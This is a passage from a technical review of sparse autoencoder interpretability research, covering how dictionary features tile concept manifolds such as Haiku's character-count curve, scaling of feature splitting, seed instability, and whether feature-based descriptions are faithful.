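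In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove more generally that adding a suitable extra direction lowers the expected loss even when perpendicular directions already span a feature's whole subspace. Their proof applies to autoencoders with an $\ell_1$ penalty, not to those that cap the number of active features.

A cap can force splitting for another reason. Suppose that a feature fills $d$ dimensions but only $k$ directions may be active at once, with $k < d$. Dalili and Mahdavi show that keeping the error below $\varepsilon$, for vectors of length $t$, takes a number of directions that grows at least as fast as

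$$\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}.$$

With six dimensions and two active directions, the exponent is 2, so halving the permitted error requires four times as many directions. This result doesn't apply to Haiku's curve, because the proof assumes that the vectors fill out a patch of the subspace in every direction, and a curve has only one dimension. The error from interpolating between two neighbors on a smooth curve shrinks roughly with the square of their spacing, so halving the error takes only about 1.4 times as many features. It isn't surprising that as few as ten features can follow Haiku's curve closely.

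### Capture, shattering and dilution

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) ask what it means for a dictionary to represent a manifold well. Like Modell and colleagues, they treat an activation $x$ as a sum of points, one on the manifold of each concept present.

A dictionary captures a manifold of extrinsic dimension $k$ if some fixed group $S^*$ of at most $k$ features reconstructs every point on it:

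$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i\in S^*} z_i(x)\,D_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon .$$

Here $D_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $z_i(x)$ is its activation. In the ideal case, the features work like coordinate axes. They all stay active along the whole manifold, and their activations change smoothly as the point moves.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows under three conditions. The dictionary must contain $k$ features whose directions span the manifold's subspace, the reconstruction error must be small, and the directions in the dictionary must be nearly perpendicular to one another. For the last condition, let $\mu$ be the largest cosine, ignoring sign, between any two directions. The theorem requires

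$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}.$$

To see where this number comes from in a simple case, let $x$ be the sum of the $k$ right directions, each of length one. The inner product of $x$ with any right direction is at least $1-(k-1)\mu$, because the other $k-1$ can subtract at most $\mu$ each. Its inner product with any wrong direction is at most $k\mu$. Every right direction is therefore certain to match $x$ better than any wrong one if $1-(k-1)\mu > k\mu$, which rearranges to the condition above.

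For a circle, with $k = 2$, the limit on the cosine is 1/3, so any two directions in the dictionary must be more than 70 degrees apart. For Haiku's six-dimensional curve, the limit is 1/11, or about 85 degrees. Features that tile a curve cannot satisfy this condition. Any ten directions in six dimensions include a pair with a cosine of at least 0.27, about three times the limit. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so capture is still possible without it but no longer guaranteed.

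The guarantee also concerns an idealized procedure, which selects directions one at a time and can give them negative weights. A trained encoder computes all its activations in one step and normally keeps them at zero or above. That matters even for a circle. With no negative activations, two directions can reproduce only the arc between them, and covering a circle around the origin takes three. If the three point 120 degrees apart, at angles $\theta_j$, the activations

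$$z_j = \tfrac23\big(1+\cos(\theta-\theta_j)\big)$$

reproduce every point exactly, and all three features are active almost everywhere. This is capture in spirit, though it uses one more feature than the definition allows.

When a dictionary spends more features on a manifold than capture needs, Bhalla and colleagues call the result tiling, and they distinguish two forms. In shattering, each feature responds to its own patch, with little overlap. In dilution, several features respond to every point, and the active group changes gradually along the manifold. On a circle, the possibilities look like this:

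| Arrangement | Features | Active at each point | Arc covered by each | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 3 | 3 | Whole circle | Exact |
| Shattering | 12 | 1 | 30° | Jumps from one direction to the next |
| Overlapping pairs | 12 | 2 | 60° | Exact |
| Dilution | 12 | 5 | 150° | Can be exact, but redundant |

When only one feature is active at a time, a point at the edge of a feature's arc is 15 degrees from the nearest feature direction, which leaves an error of 26 percent of the point's length. Letting two neighboring features share each arc removes the error. Haiku's features resemble the third arrangement, which has no name in Bhalla and colleagues' scheme.

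### Synthetic manifolds and a best sparsity near 4

To test the theory on data whose structure they knew, Bhalla and colleagues built 48 manifolds, six variants each of eight types: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They placed each manifold in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space and formed each data point by adding together points from four manifolds. They then trained autoencoders with 512 features on 2 million of these sums, each with a fixed number of active features between 3 and 25.

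The main score measures how much of a manifold's variance is reproduced by the few features that best explain it. The score was highest with about 4 active features. Unrelated manifolds shared features when fewer were active, while with many more, redundant features were active at each point and individual features became less specific, as in dilution.

The best value, 4 active features, is hard to reconcile with the definition of capture. The eight types need between one and four dimensions each, 2.6 on average, so four manifolds at once need about 10. An autoencoder limited to 4 active features can give each manifold only one, but a circle needs two coordinates. Another of the paper's measures, based on which features tend to be active together, separated the manifolds most cleanly at 8 to 16 active features, which is close to the 10 or so dimensions needed. The main score may favor lower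 values because it counts only a few features for each manifold, and so penalizes spreading a manifold across more of them. The evidence for a decline below 4 also comes from a single setting, 3, the only lower value tested.

The experiment is more convincing at the other end of the range, where the permitted number of active features is well above what the manifolds require. The trained dictionary then uses the surplus too.

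### Dictionaries for Llama

Bhalla and colleagues then trained autoencoders on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They used five designs, which differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity, and gave each autoencoder 32,768 or 65,536 features. Of the 25 autoencoders they list, 16 qualified for the analysis by explaining more than 85 percent of the variance. The test concepts included colors, temperatures, ages, places, days and years, each in a fixed sentence such as "They are 40 years old."

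For each concept, the researchers added features one at a time, in order of how much variance they explained. The total variance explained leveled off only when the number of features was well above the manifold's extrinsic dimension. The researchers conclude that no compact group of features captures these manifolds and that current autoencoders dilute them across many features.

That is probably right as a general description, but the published curve is an average over concepts and designs, so it could hide some manifolds that a dictionary captures compactly. The choice of sentences may also matter. One template asks for the color that goes with a hexadecimal code. An autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens of ordinary text probably didn't learn dedicated features for such prompts, and may reconstruct the activations from features it learned for other purposes.

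Work on another model supports the same conclusion. In Mistral 7B, the months lie on a ring, which spans two dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi examined 77 dictionary features that respond to month names. The 12 that contribute most to the ring account for only 28 percent of the set's total activation.

Most of the autoencoders learned some features for years that respond to the last digit, becoming active every ten years, and others that carry information about the decade. This way of dividing the manifold is neither compact nor local. In principle, ten features for the digit and twenty for the decade could identify each of 200 years with two active at a time, whereas giving every year its own feature would take 200 features.

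The ten-year regularity may come more from tokenization than from how the model represents time. Llama 3.1's tokenizer splits a four-digit year after the third digit, so "1975" becomes "197" and "5". Bhalla and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of "The date is 1975", which is the "5". A feature that activates every ten years could be a feature for that final digit, and the decade information would have to come from the token before it. These features are therefore weak evidence about how dictionaries divide a smooth curve. They also show that a large, overlapping group of features can be well organized, although Bhalla and colleagues describe dilution as having no coherent organizing principle.

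Character counts don't have this complication, because no token spells out the count.

### Count features in open models

Sinii and Balagansky looked for count features in public dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-2, using the layer in each model where a probe predicted the count best. They ranked features by how much their average activation varied with the count. This finds features whose activation rises and then falls as the count grows, which a search for steady increases would miss. Among the top 20 in each model, the peaks are spread over almost the whole range from 0 to 149 characters. One Llama feature peaks near 62 characters and one Gemma feature near 69. GPT-2's features are less cleanly tuned and tend to be most active near the ends of the line.

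The researchers also projected the average activation for each count onto the subspace spanned by the selected features. In Llama and Gemma, the projected curve nearly overlaps the full one in the first five principal components, though the match is weaker in the sixth for Llama. GPT-2 shows larger gaps, as expected given its poorly ordered curve.

This test is weaker than the one on Haiku. Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the curve from the features' actual activations, so the activations had to encode the count. A projection ignores the activations and tests only whether the directions, with any weights, could reproduce the curve. In Llama, the curve lies almost entirely in three dimensions, so the span of many directions selected for their link to the count has a good chance of containing nearly all of it. The result shows that the curve lies in the span of these features, which is one part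 of capture, but not that a small group of them represents the curve.

Automatic labels were little help in finding these features. A language model writes each label, a short description, after reading passages where the feature is active. Sinii and Balagansky found that the descriptions often sounded plausible but missed the features' role in tracking position. Pieces of text that appear 62 characters into a line share no particular words or topic, so the labeling model would have to count characters to notice the pattern.

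Feature labels can work better when the quantity is apparent from the words in the text. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of Bhalla and colleagues' work, gives the example of Llama's temperature manifold. A feature labeled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end, and a feature about extreme heat is active at the other. Each label is accurate for its part of the manifold, but neither refers to a temperature scale.

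### Where Haiku's ten features belong

Haiku's count features are not a case of capture, because there are ten of them for a curve with an extrinsic dimension of six, and different features are active on different parts of the line. But ten is only three more than the minimum if the dictionary measures activations from the curve's mean. A group without negative activations then needs at least seven directions to surround that mean in six dimensions, just as it needs three for a circle. Bhalla and colleagues expect a diluted manifold to involve far more features than dimensions, often about ten times as many.

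They use the couplings between features to tell shattering from dilution. Two features have a positive coupling if they are active together more often than expected, given how often each is active and which other features are active. Let $\rho$ be the average sign of the couplings over all pairs in a group, counting +1 for positive and −1 for negative. A large group is shattered if $\rho$ is strongly negative and diluted if it is near zero.

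No one has published couplings for Haiku, but the overlaps between features allow a rough estimate. Ten features form 45 pairs. Suppose that the features are evenly spaced and exactly two are active at each count. The 9 pairs of neighbors are then active together more often than chance, and the other 36 pairs are never active together. If the couplings follow this pattern, $\rho = (9-36)/45 = -0.6$, which suggests shattering. If three features are active at each count, the 8 pairs that are two places apart also overlap slightly more than chance, and $\rho$ becomes $(17-28)/45 \approx -0.24$, which could be classified as dilution. Gurnee and colleagues report two or three active features, so the label depends on how much the features overlap and on the cutoff chosen between shattering and dilution.

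The ten features are best described as neither shattering nor dilution. As in shattering, each feature covers a limited stretch of the curve, and distant features are not active together. But in pure shattering the reconstruction would jump between ten fixed directions, while in Haiku the overlap between features lets it follow the curve. The overlap is not redundant as it would be in dilution, because the relative activity of two neighbors encodes the position between their peaks.

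Gurnee and colleagues selected the ten features for their smooth profiles and large variation, which would have excluded features that carry the count less cleanly, so Haiku's dictionary may look tidier than it is. They also show three features that all respond between about 20 and 45 characters but differ in how they depend on the line width. A fair comparison would require running Bhalla and colleagues' test on Haiku, adding features in order of the variance they explain until the total variance explained stops rising. If the total stopped rising at about ten features, the count would be an exception to the dilution that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama. If it kept rising, the ten would be the cleanest members of a larger, more redundant group.

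## Whether larger dictionaries cut the curve more finely

The dictionary for Haiku has 10 million features, and ten of them track the character count. If dividing the curve among more features always lowers the training loss a little, a dictionary of 100 million might use thirty or more, and the number ten would reflect the size of the dictionary rather than anything in Haiku. It would also leave fewer features for rare concepts. Before anyone had found the count features, Bricken, Batson and colleagues asked in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* how to choose a dictionary large enough to find every feature without splitting a true one into parts. Michaud and colleagues later worked out when this splitting would become excessive.

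### How a dictionary allocates its features

Their model assumes that each dictionary feature serves only one concept and that different concepts occupy perpendicular subspaces. The training loss is then a sum over concepts,

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N .$$

Here $p_i$ is how often concept $i$ occurs, $n_i$ is the number of dictionary features allocated to it, and $L_i(n_i)$ is its remaining loss. The best allocation puts each additional feature where it lowers the total loss most.

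If a concept is either present or absent, one feature is enough to represent it, and a second does not lower the loss. A dictionary of $N$ features then learns the $N$ most common concepts. If a concept lies on a manifold, even a hundredth feature may lower the loss slightly. When the concept is common enough, that small reduction can exceed the reduction from representing a rare concept for the first time.

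Michaud and colleagues assume that both quantities follow power laws:

$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}, \qquad L(n) \propto n^{-\beta}.$$

A large $\alpha$ means frequency falls steeply from common concepts to rare ones. A small $\beta$ means finer tiling keeps lowering the loss even when the tiling is already fine. The best allocation is $n_i \propto i^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma = (1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)$.

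The bad regime occurs exactly when $\beta < \alpha$. Then $\gamma > 1$, and the most common manifolds take up a fixed share of the dictionary however large it gets. The number of concepts with at least one feature grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times larger has features for only five times as many concepts. When $\beta > \alpha$, the number of concepts grows in proportion to $N$.

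A single manifold can do most of the damage. In a simulation with $\alpha = 0.5$, only the most common concept was a manifold, and a dictionary of 100 million features found just 3 million concepts. One can check this by hand. If the manifold has $n$ features and the dictionary has found $D$ concepts, the next tile and the next concept should lower the loss equally:

$$\beta\, n^{-(1+\beta)} = D^{-(1+\alpha)} .$$

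With $\beta = 0.05$ and 100 million features in total, this gives about 97 million tiles and 2.9 million concepts.

### Why a curve is less dangerous than a sphere

In the toy example of a circle with 4, 8 or 24 features, the gains from finer tiling shrink quickly. If a dictionary has $n$ evenly spaced directions and reconstructs every point exactly, the average total activation is

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n} .$$

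This cannot fall below 1, so only the excess over 1 affects the allocation. For large $n$, the excess falls as $1/n^2$, so $\beta = 2$. That is far above the $\alpha$ of 0.5 in the simulation, so a circle would not take up most of the dictionary.

Higher-dimensional manifolds can take up more of a dictionary because halving the spacing between tiles requires many more tiles. When Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions, they measured a $\beta$ of roughly 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 features. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 150 synthetic manifolds. Intrinsic dimension determined how fast reconstruction improved with dictionary size, and curvature determined how much error remained at the largest size. Haiku's count curve bends through six dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is one, so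 it should behave more like the circle than the spheres.

Even outside the bad regime, larger dictionaries can still cut common curves more finely. In the model, the number of tiles on the most common manifold grows as $N^\gamma$ even when $\beta > \alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 2$, a dictionary 100 times larger would use ten times as many tiles. These tiles would be a tiny share of the dictionary, so the dictionary would miss few rare concepts.

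This growth probably has a limit. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) considers a very wide dictionary and finds an optimal solution with one feature for each data point. Points on the same ray can share a feature, which lowers the number needed. If all tokens with the same count had activations on one ray, the count curve could use at most 150 features. Real activations scatter around the curve, so this limit is only a guide.

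Variation in feature strength may stop the splitting much earlier. When the points varied in length between 0.5 and 2, the autoencoders of Michaud and colleagues stopped improving at about two features per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. They consider this the best argument against the bad regime, because features in real models vary in strength. At two features per dimension, six dimensions would give 12 features, close to the ten in Haiku. This is probably a coincidence, because each of Haiku's count features has a single peak. A feature aligned with an axis would be active wherever that coordinate is positive, which on a winding curve could mean several separate stretches.

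### What real dictionaries show

To estimate $\alpha$, Michaud and colleagues ranked the features of public Gemma dictionaries by how often they are active. Frequency fell with rank as a power law, with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74, from which they inferred an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the exponent is $1+\alpha$, so $\alpha$ would be between −0.43 and −0.26. Taken literally, that would put these dictionaries well within the good regime. The estimate is weak either way, because it uses the frequencies of dictionary features in place of those of concepts, and tiling changes the relationship between the two.

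They also looked directly for fine tiling. If many features share one curve, neighboring features should point in almost the same direction. In dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, few features had a neighbor that close. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 features whose cosine similarity with their nearest neighbor was above 0.97. In the one they examined, none of those neighbors activated at any point in more than 250 million tokens. Near-duplicates were more common in a dictionary for the image model Inception v1, but they could be copies rather than tiles.

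This check would miss moderate splitting, such as a curve divided among ten features, because neighbors on a circle exceed a similarity of 0.97 only when there are at least 26 features. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries are in the bad regime.

A dictionary can use many features for one object even when the object is not curved. In many models, a few enormous activation values cause most of the variance to lie along a single direction, which one feature could reconstruct. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that dictionaries for ten models used 38 to 106 features partly aligned with that direction, and at most 2.6 percent of these reappeared in another training run. The dictionaries limited how many features could be active but not how strongly. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the size of the activations in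 GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important features that reappeared rose from 6.4 to 94.9 percent. The hill-shaped tuning curves in Haiku are still evidence of a bend, but the number of hills needs separate evidence.

### The case for a canonical tiling

Gurnee and colleagues trained crosscoders of different sizes on Haiku and found that the count features had very similar ranges across sizes, including the gradual widening at higher counts. The decoder directions also had a fairly consistent geometry, with the same ringing. They call this tiling "in some sense canonical" and conclude that the runaway splitting Michaud and colleagues describe does not occur here.

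If the ranges stay the same as the dictionary grows, the result is stronger than the good regime requires, since that regime allows the number of tiles to grow slowly. Constant ranges would suggest that finer tiling no longer brings any gain. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the dictionary sizes differed, which the paper does not give. With the exponents used above for a curve, doubling the dictionary would add only about 40 percent more tiles, which could be hard to see.

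The paper's explanation is that the start of the line provides a fixed anchor. A circle has no such point, so one can rotate a tiling of it without changing the loss. A curve with an end doesn't allow this rotation, which could make the features settle in the same places each time. But an anchor doesn't explain why the features have a particular width, since one could start at the same anchor and use twice as many narrower tiles. The width might instead come from the precision of Haiku's estimate of the character count. If that estimate is typically off by 5 characters, a feature couldn't reliably pick out exactly 42 characters.

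Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) use "canonical" more strictly in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no feature divides into simpler ones. Similar ranges in several dictionaries are evidence of uniqueness, but not of completeness or atomicity.

### Three features for the same stretch

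The three count features that Gurnee and colleagues found active between about 20 and 45 characters are an example of splitting. One responds at every line width, another responds more on long lines, and the third responds more to tokens close to the line limit.

The three cover the same stretch of the count, so they don't tile it more finely. This looks more like an effect Leask and colleagues illustrate with colored shapes. A small dictionary can represent three colors and three shapes with six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can have nine features, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. The sparsity penalty favors the nine, even though color and shape are independent and a "blue square" feature adds no information.

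A larger dictionary could replace ten features for the count and five for the line width with as many as 50 features, each for one combination of count and width. Their average responses to the count might look exactly like those of the original ten. So finding that features respond to similar ranges of counts in dictionaries of different sizes doesn't show that the number of count features stays the same.

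The second variable is probably real, since Haiku has to compute how close the limit is, and Gurnee and colleagues found separate features for that. The dictionary may be responsible for combining that variable with the count. The example of colored shapes doesn't fit perfectly, though, because the combined features there replace the simple ones, while Haiku has a feature that ignores the line width alongside the two that depend on it.

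*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) recommends testing whether split features have distinct causal roles. For the three count features, one could replace the activity of the long-line feature with that of the near-limit feature, leaving the count unchanged, and measure the probability of a newline. A change in that probability would show that the distinction affects Haiku's prediction. Comparing the features' decoder directions would also help. If they differ mainly within the six-dimensional count subspace, the dictionary has divided the count itself, whereas a difference mainly outside it represents something else.

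### Changing the size and the random seed

To test what larger dictionaries add, Leask and colleagues moved features between eight GPT-2 small dictionaries, which ranged from 768 to 98,304 features. They called a feature from a larger dictionary novel if its cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller one was below 0.7. Adding novel features usually improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction, so they supplied information it had missed, while adding the other features usually made it worse because they repeated information already there.

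When the dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 features, 657 of the features in the larger dictionary were novel. The other 879 covered roughly what the original 768 had, so most of the added capacity went to new information and only a little to splitting. This is evidence against runaway tiling at that size, although a new tile far enough from the old ones would also count as novel. These dictionaries are also thousands of times smaller than Haiku's.

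However, larger dictionaries did combine concepts. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 features. The second autoencoder broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts including science, famous people and Germany. It used 2,304 parts in total and explained 55 percent of the variance in the directions.

Dictionaries of the same size can also differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They paired features across two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if its two encoder directions and its two decoder directions each had a similarity of at least 0.7. Dictionaries of about 32,000 features for Pythia-160m shared only 42 percent of them, and dictionaries of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent.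 In Pythia, the overlap fell as the dictionaries grew.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that some of this instability comes from manifolds, since different tilings can represent the same manifold equally well. But sliding the tiles along a finely tiled curve would not produce unmatched decoder directions. If neighboring features are less than 90 degrees apart, shifting the tiling by half a step leaves every new direction within 45 degrees of an old one, and the similarity threshold of 0.7 allows about 46 degrees.

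A better explanation is that the dictionaries have different axes within a shared subspace. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 with different seeds. About 52 percent of features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, while about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. The unstable features lay in subspaces that recurred across runs, and they mattered less for predicting the next token.

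None of these studies measured count features. Haiku's count features could be among the minority or majority of features that reproduce across runs, so a low average overlap does not mean that they are unstable. They could also pass the 0.7 test while peaking at different counts in each run.

### A test for the count features

To settle the question, one would train dictionaries of widely different sizes on the same activations, with several seeds for each size, and compare their tuning curves. Count features should be selected by the same rule in every dictionary. The text should include many line widths, with a separate tuning curve for each width, so that features combining count and width can be identified.

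| As the dictionary grows | With a different seed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More features with narrower ranges | Peaks may move | The dictionary's size sets the tiling |
| Same number and ranges | Same peaks | The tiling is canonical |
| Same number and ranges | Peaks move | The width is meaningful, but the positions are arbitrary |
| Same ranges but more features, which differ by line width | Same preferences for line width | The dictionary combines the count with a second variable |

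Comparisons of dictionary size must also keep the amount of training data fixed, because a dictionary trained on too little data could look unstable for reasons unrelated to its size. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of closely matching features rose from 2 percent at 5 million tokens to 29 percent at 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to its final quality.

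Comparing dictionaries of equal size across layers could also help show whether the model's precision or the dictionary's size sets the width of the count features. Haiku's estimate of the count gets sharper from layer to layer, so the features should be narrower in later layers if the model's precision sets their width, while depth should matter less if dictionary size does.

Part of this comparison is possible with existing dictionaries. Public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B have from about 16,000 to at least 262,000 features, and the exponents used above predict four times as many tiles for that sixteenfold increase. These dictionaries cannot show the effect of the seed, because every dictionary in the collection started from the same seed, according to what the developers told Paulo and Belrose.

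## Whether features give a faithful or a fragmented description

Even if every dictionary divided the count curve at the same ten places, ten features might not be a good way to describe it, because a description can be accurate and still be split into too many pieces. For example, a timetable that lists 91 bus departures can be as accurate as the rule "every ten minutes from 6:00 to 21:00", but someone who has only the timetable has more to read and may never notice the rule.

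A description of a model can be faithful in three senses: it can reconstruct the activations, correctly predict how changing one part of the description will change the model's behavior, or identify the variables that the model computes with. A description can be faithful in one sense but not another. For example, the circle of months in Llama fits the activations well, but the model adds months as ordinary numbers. Fragmentation makes a description longer and harder to read, but a fragmented description can still be faithful.

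For the character count in Haiku, the evidence on the three senses looks like this:

| Sense of "faithful" | Ten features | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructs activations | Closely, for averages | Closely, for averages |
| Predicts interventions | Not reported | Substituting one count for another moves line breaks, but this doesn't test the shape |
| Names the model's variables | Names stretches of the count | Names the count |

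Gurnee and colleagues claim that the features and the curve are dual, meaning that they are two views of the same object. They also claim that an account that stops at the features carries a "complexity tax", because it is true but needlessly complicated. These claims need different tests, since the first concerns whether the feature description is true and the second whether it is more complicated than necessary.

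### How far the two descriptions are equivalent

According to the duality claim, the activations of the count features completely describe the model's representation of the count, apart from reconstruction error. The claim also applies to computation, so one can describe a boundary head either as a set of interactions between features or as a twist of one curve onto another.

For attention scores, the equivalence follows from algebra. Suppose that the count features have directions $d_a$ and activations $f_a$, and the line width features have directions $e_b$ and activations $g_b$. The head's score is then

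$$\Big(\sum_a f_a d_a\Big)^{\!\top} W_Q^\top W_K \Big(\sum_b g_b e_b\Big) = \sum_{a,b} f_a\, g_b\, \big(d_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, e_b\big).$$

Each term in the last pair of brackets is a fixed number, called a virtual weight, that gives the strength of one pairing. With ten features of each kind there are up to 100 pairings, but if two features of each kind are active, only four pairings contribute to the score. When the features reconstruct the two vectors well, the pairings and the twist give the same score.

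The argument depends on an attention score being linear in each of its two inputs, so it doesn't carry over to MLPs, whose outputs aren't linear in their inputs. Some steps also have no known curve, such as predicting the word "aluminum", which Gurnee and colleagues described using features alone.

The features also contain some information that the curve omits. Three of the count features respond to the same stretch of the line but depend differently on the line width, and the curve loses this difference because it passes through averages over all widths. If the model uses the difference, the features are the more complete description, and the duality between features and curve is only approximate.

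### Where the extra cost arises

Measured roughly by how many numbers each description takes, the features are far more compact than the plotted curve. Plotting 150 mean vectors in six dimensions takes 900 numbers, while ten feature directions take 60, plus about as many for the encoder. A sum of six Fourier waves would take 36 and capture at most 10 percent less variance than the principal components.

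Features become unwieldy when they are used to describe what the model does with the count. Take the three-circle curve used earlier to illustrate twisting, with a period of 160 characters, and a head whose offset is 5. Suppose that the ten features of each kind peak 15 characters apart and that each feature's direction is the point on the curve at its peak. The virtual weights then depend only on how far apart the peaks are.

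| Width feature's peak minus count feature's peak | Virtual weight |
|---|---|
| −15 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0.91 |
| 15 | 0.67 |
| 30 | −0.27 |

The table suggests that the head mostly matches each count with an equal width. The true offset of 5 characters shows up only in the uneven weights on either side of zero, and a reader would have to interpolate to find it. The pair of features that led the researchers to the first boundary head is also only a rough guide to the offset. One feature is for widths of 40 to 60 characters and the other is for counts of 35 to 50. The midpoints of these ranges differ by 7.5 characters, but the ranges are 15 to 20 characters wide.

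Describing three boundary heads would take either 300 virtual weights or three offsets and a description of the curves that all the heads share. The offsets also make it clear that the heads work at any line width, which a reader of the weights would have to check pair by pair. The geometric account led Gurnee and colleagues to predict further boundary heads before they found them, whereas a list of pairings for one head gives no reason to expect a second. The complexity tax is therefore real for this computation, and it includes both the longer description and the predictions that its reader would probably not make.

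### What the features revealed

The best argument for features is that the researchers probably would not have found the curve without them. They first tried probing and patching alone, partly to test whether features were useful, and failed. Their first probes were suited to a straight line, and they did not yet know that line width and character count were separate quantities, or where the model represented each one.

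The researchers learned from the attribution graph what to look for and where. It had separate features for the width of the previous line and the position in the current one, and each feature was active at particular tokens. Several count features were often active at once with different strengths, so the researchers suspected that these features were dividing up something continuous.

The dictionary also contained a family of features that respond to how much room was left on a line after it was broken, a quantity few people would have thought to probe for. This helps predict the next word, though it seems useless for deciding where to break lines. If a line ended 9 characters short of the limit, the next word must have at least 9 letters, or it would have fit with the space before it. Gurnee and colleagues remark that someone glancing at examples might dismiss these as generic newline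 features.

This is one team's experience, and the team understood the features only after measuring them on rewrapped text. Once the variables were known, other researchers found similar curves in open models using probes and averages, without training a dictionary. Features may therefore be more useful for identifying what to measure than for describing it afterward.

### Reading one feature at a time

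Most of the case against features concerns interpreting them one at a time. Bhalla and colleagues argue that someone interpreting a feature that covers one patch of a manifold can find no meaning in it, or a false one. Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of this work took place, compares such features to the blind men who each describe a different part of an elephant.

Steering with a single feature has a similar problem. If the count is 42 and someone adds the direction of a feature that peaks at 100 to make the model treat the line as longer, the model receives two conflicting counts instead of a larger one. On the three-circle curve, an equal mixture of the vectors for 42 and 100 has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. Changing the count properly requires lowering the features for the old value as well as raising those for the new one.

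Bhalla and colleagues blame many of the disappointing results on people treating each direction as a complete concept. They do not conclude that the dictionaries have failed, because an autoencoder that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry somewhere in its features. One of their comparisons supports this view: dictionaries with different designs had poorly matched directions, but their activations agreed closely on points from a single manifold. Some agreement was expected, since all the dictionaries were reconstructing the same points.

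This defense works better for Haiku's count features than for dictionaries in general. Haiku's ten features have orderly, overlapping ranges, so they are easy to read as a group once someone has assembled them. When a dictionary dilutes a manifold across many redundant features, there may be no such group to read. Bhalla and colleagues call for methods that treat geometric objects as basic units.

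The design of a dictionary also affects which geometry it can show. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, explain that a feature in an ordinary autoencoder responds on one side of a flat boundary, but that when only a fixed number of features can be active at once, each responds within a wedge of directions. Their alternative, SpaDE, has features that respond to the distance from learned points and tile curved shapes well. But when Bhalla and colleagues trained SpaDE on Llama, it explained only about 62 percent of the variance, versus more than 85 percent for the dictionaries used in their main analysis, so a dictionary that tiles curved shapes better can be less faithful in the first sense.

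### Why the placement of features needs explaining

A more basic objection is that even perfect features would leave something unexplained. Mendel (2024), in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, proposes a test in which someone is told what every feature means, when it is active, and that the feature directions are nearly perpendicular but otherwise random. If this fully explains the activations, that person should be able to build a substitute for them that works just as well.

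Mendel argues that the substitute would fail because the positions of the directions carry information. For example, features for the days of the week lie around a circle in calendar order. Mendel considers it cheating to repair the substitute by supplying the dictionary's matrix of directions, since a large table of unexplained numbers is no easier to understand than the model's own weights.

Suppose someone gave Haiku's ten count features random directions within the six-dimensional subspace but left their labels and activations unchanged. Every label would still be correct, but the boundary heads would no longer match each count with a slightly larger width, because the heads' weights fit the original directions.

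A later reviewer agreed that the superposition hypothesis can't account for this arrangement, but thought the post conceded too much by letting the explanation include the correlations between features. The full set of pairwise correlations, 45 numbers for ten features, is nearly equivalent to the directions themselves, so it already contains the structure that needs explaining. Mendel was unsure whether a large table of correlations counts as an explanation. The character count has a shorter explanation. If the curve is a sum of a few waves, the counts where features peak approximately determine both their directions and the ringing between them.

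Such neat explanations may be uncommon. In a reply to the post, a coauthor of the work on circular features described looking through 500 clusters of features from GPT-2 small and about 2,000 from Mistral 7B. In Mistral, only the days and the months were clearly interesting, though the coauthor acknowledged that the method or the dictionaries may have been too limited to reveal more. Bhalla and colleagues consider manifolds ubiquitous in language models, but most of their examples are quantities they chose because they vary continuously. If most features have no simple arrangement, finding a curve can't reduce the complexity tax on them. Gurnee and colleagues suggest hierarchies of features and large-scale structure in the weights as other ways to simplify the description.

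### Regrouping features after training

Several groups have tried to recover whole manifolds without knowing the variable in advance. Bhalla and colleagues start from an ordinary dictionary and look for features that belong together. They record only whether each feature is active, with $s_i = 1$ if it is and $s_i = -1$ if not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, to the probability $p(s)$ of each pattern of activity:

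$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j .$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ is active. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between features $i$ and $j$, given all the others. If features A and C are active together only because each tends to be active with B, the coupling between A and C is zero, even though they are often active together.

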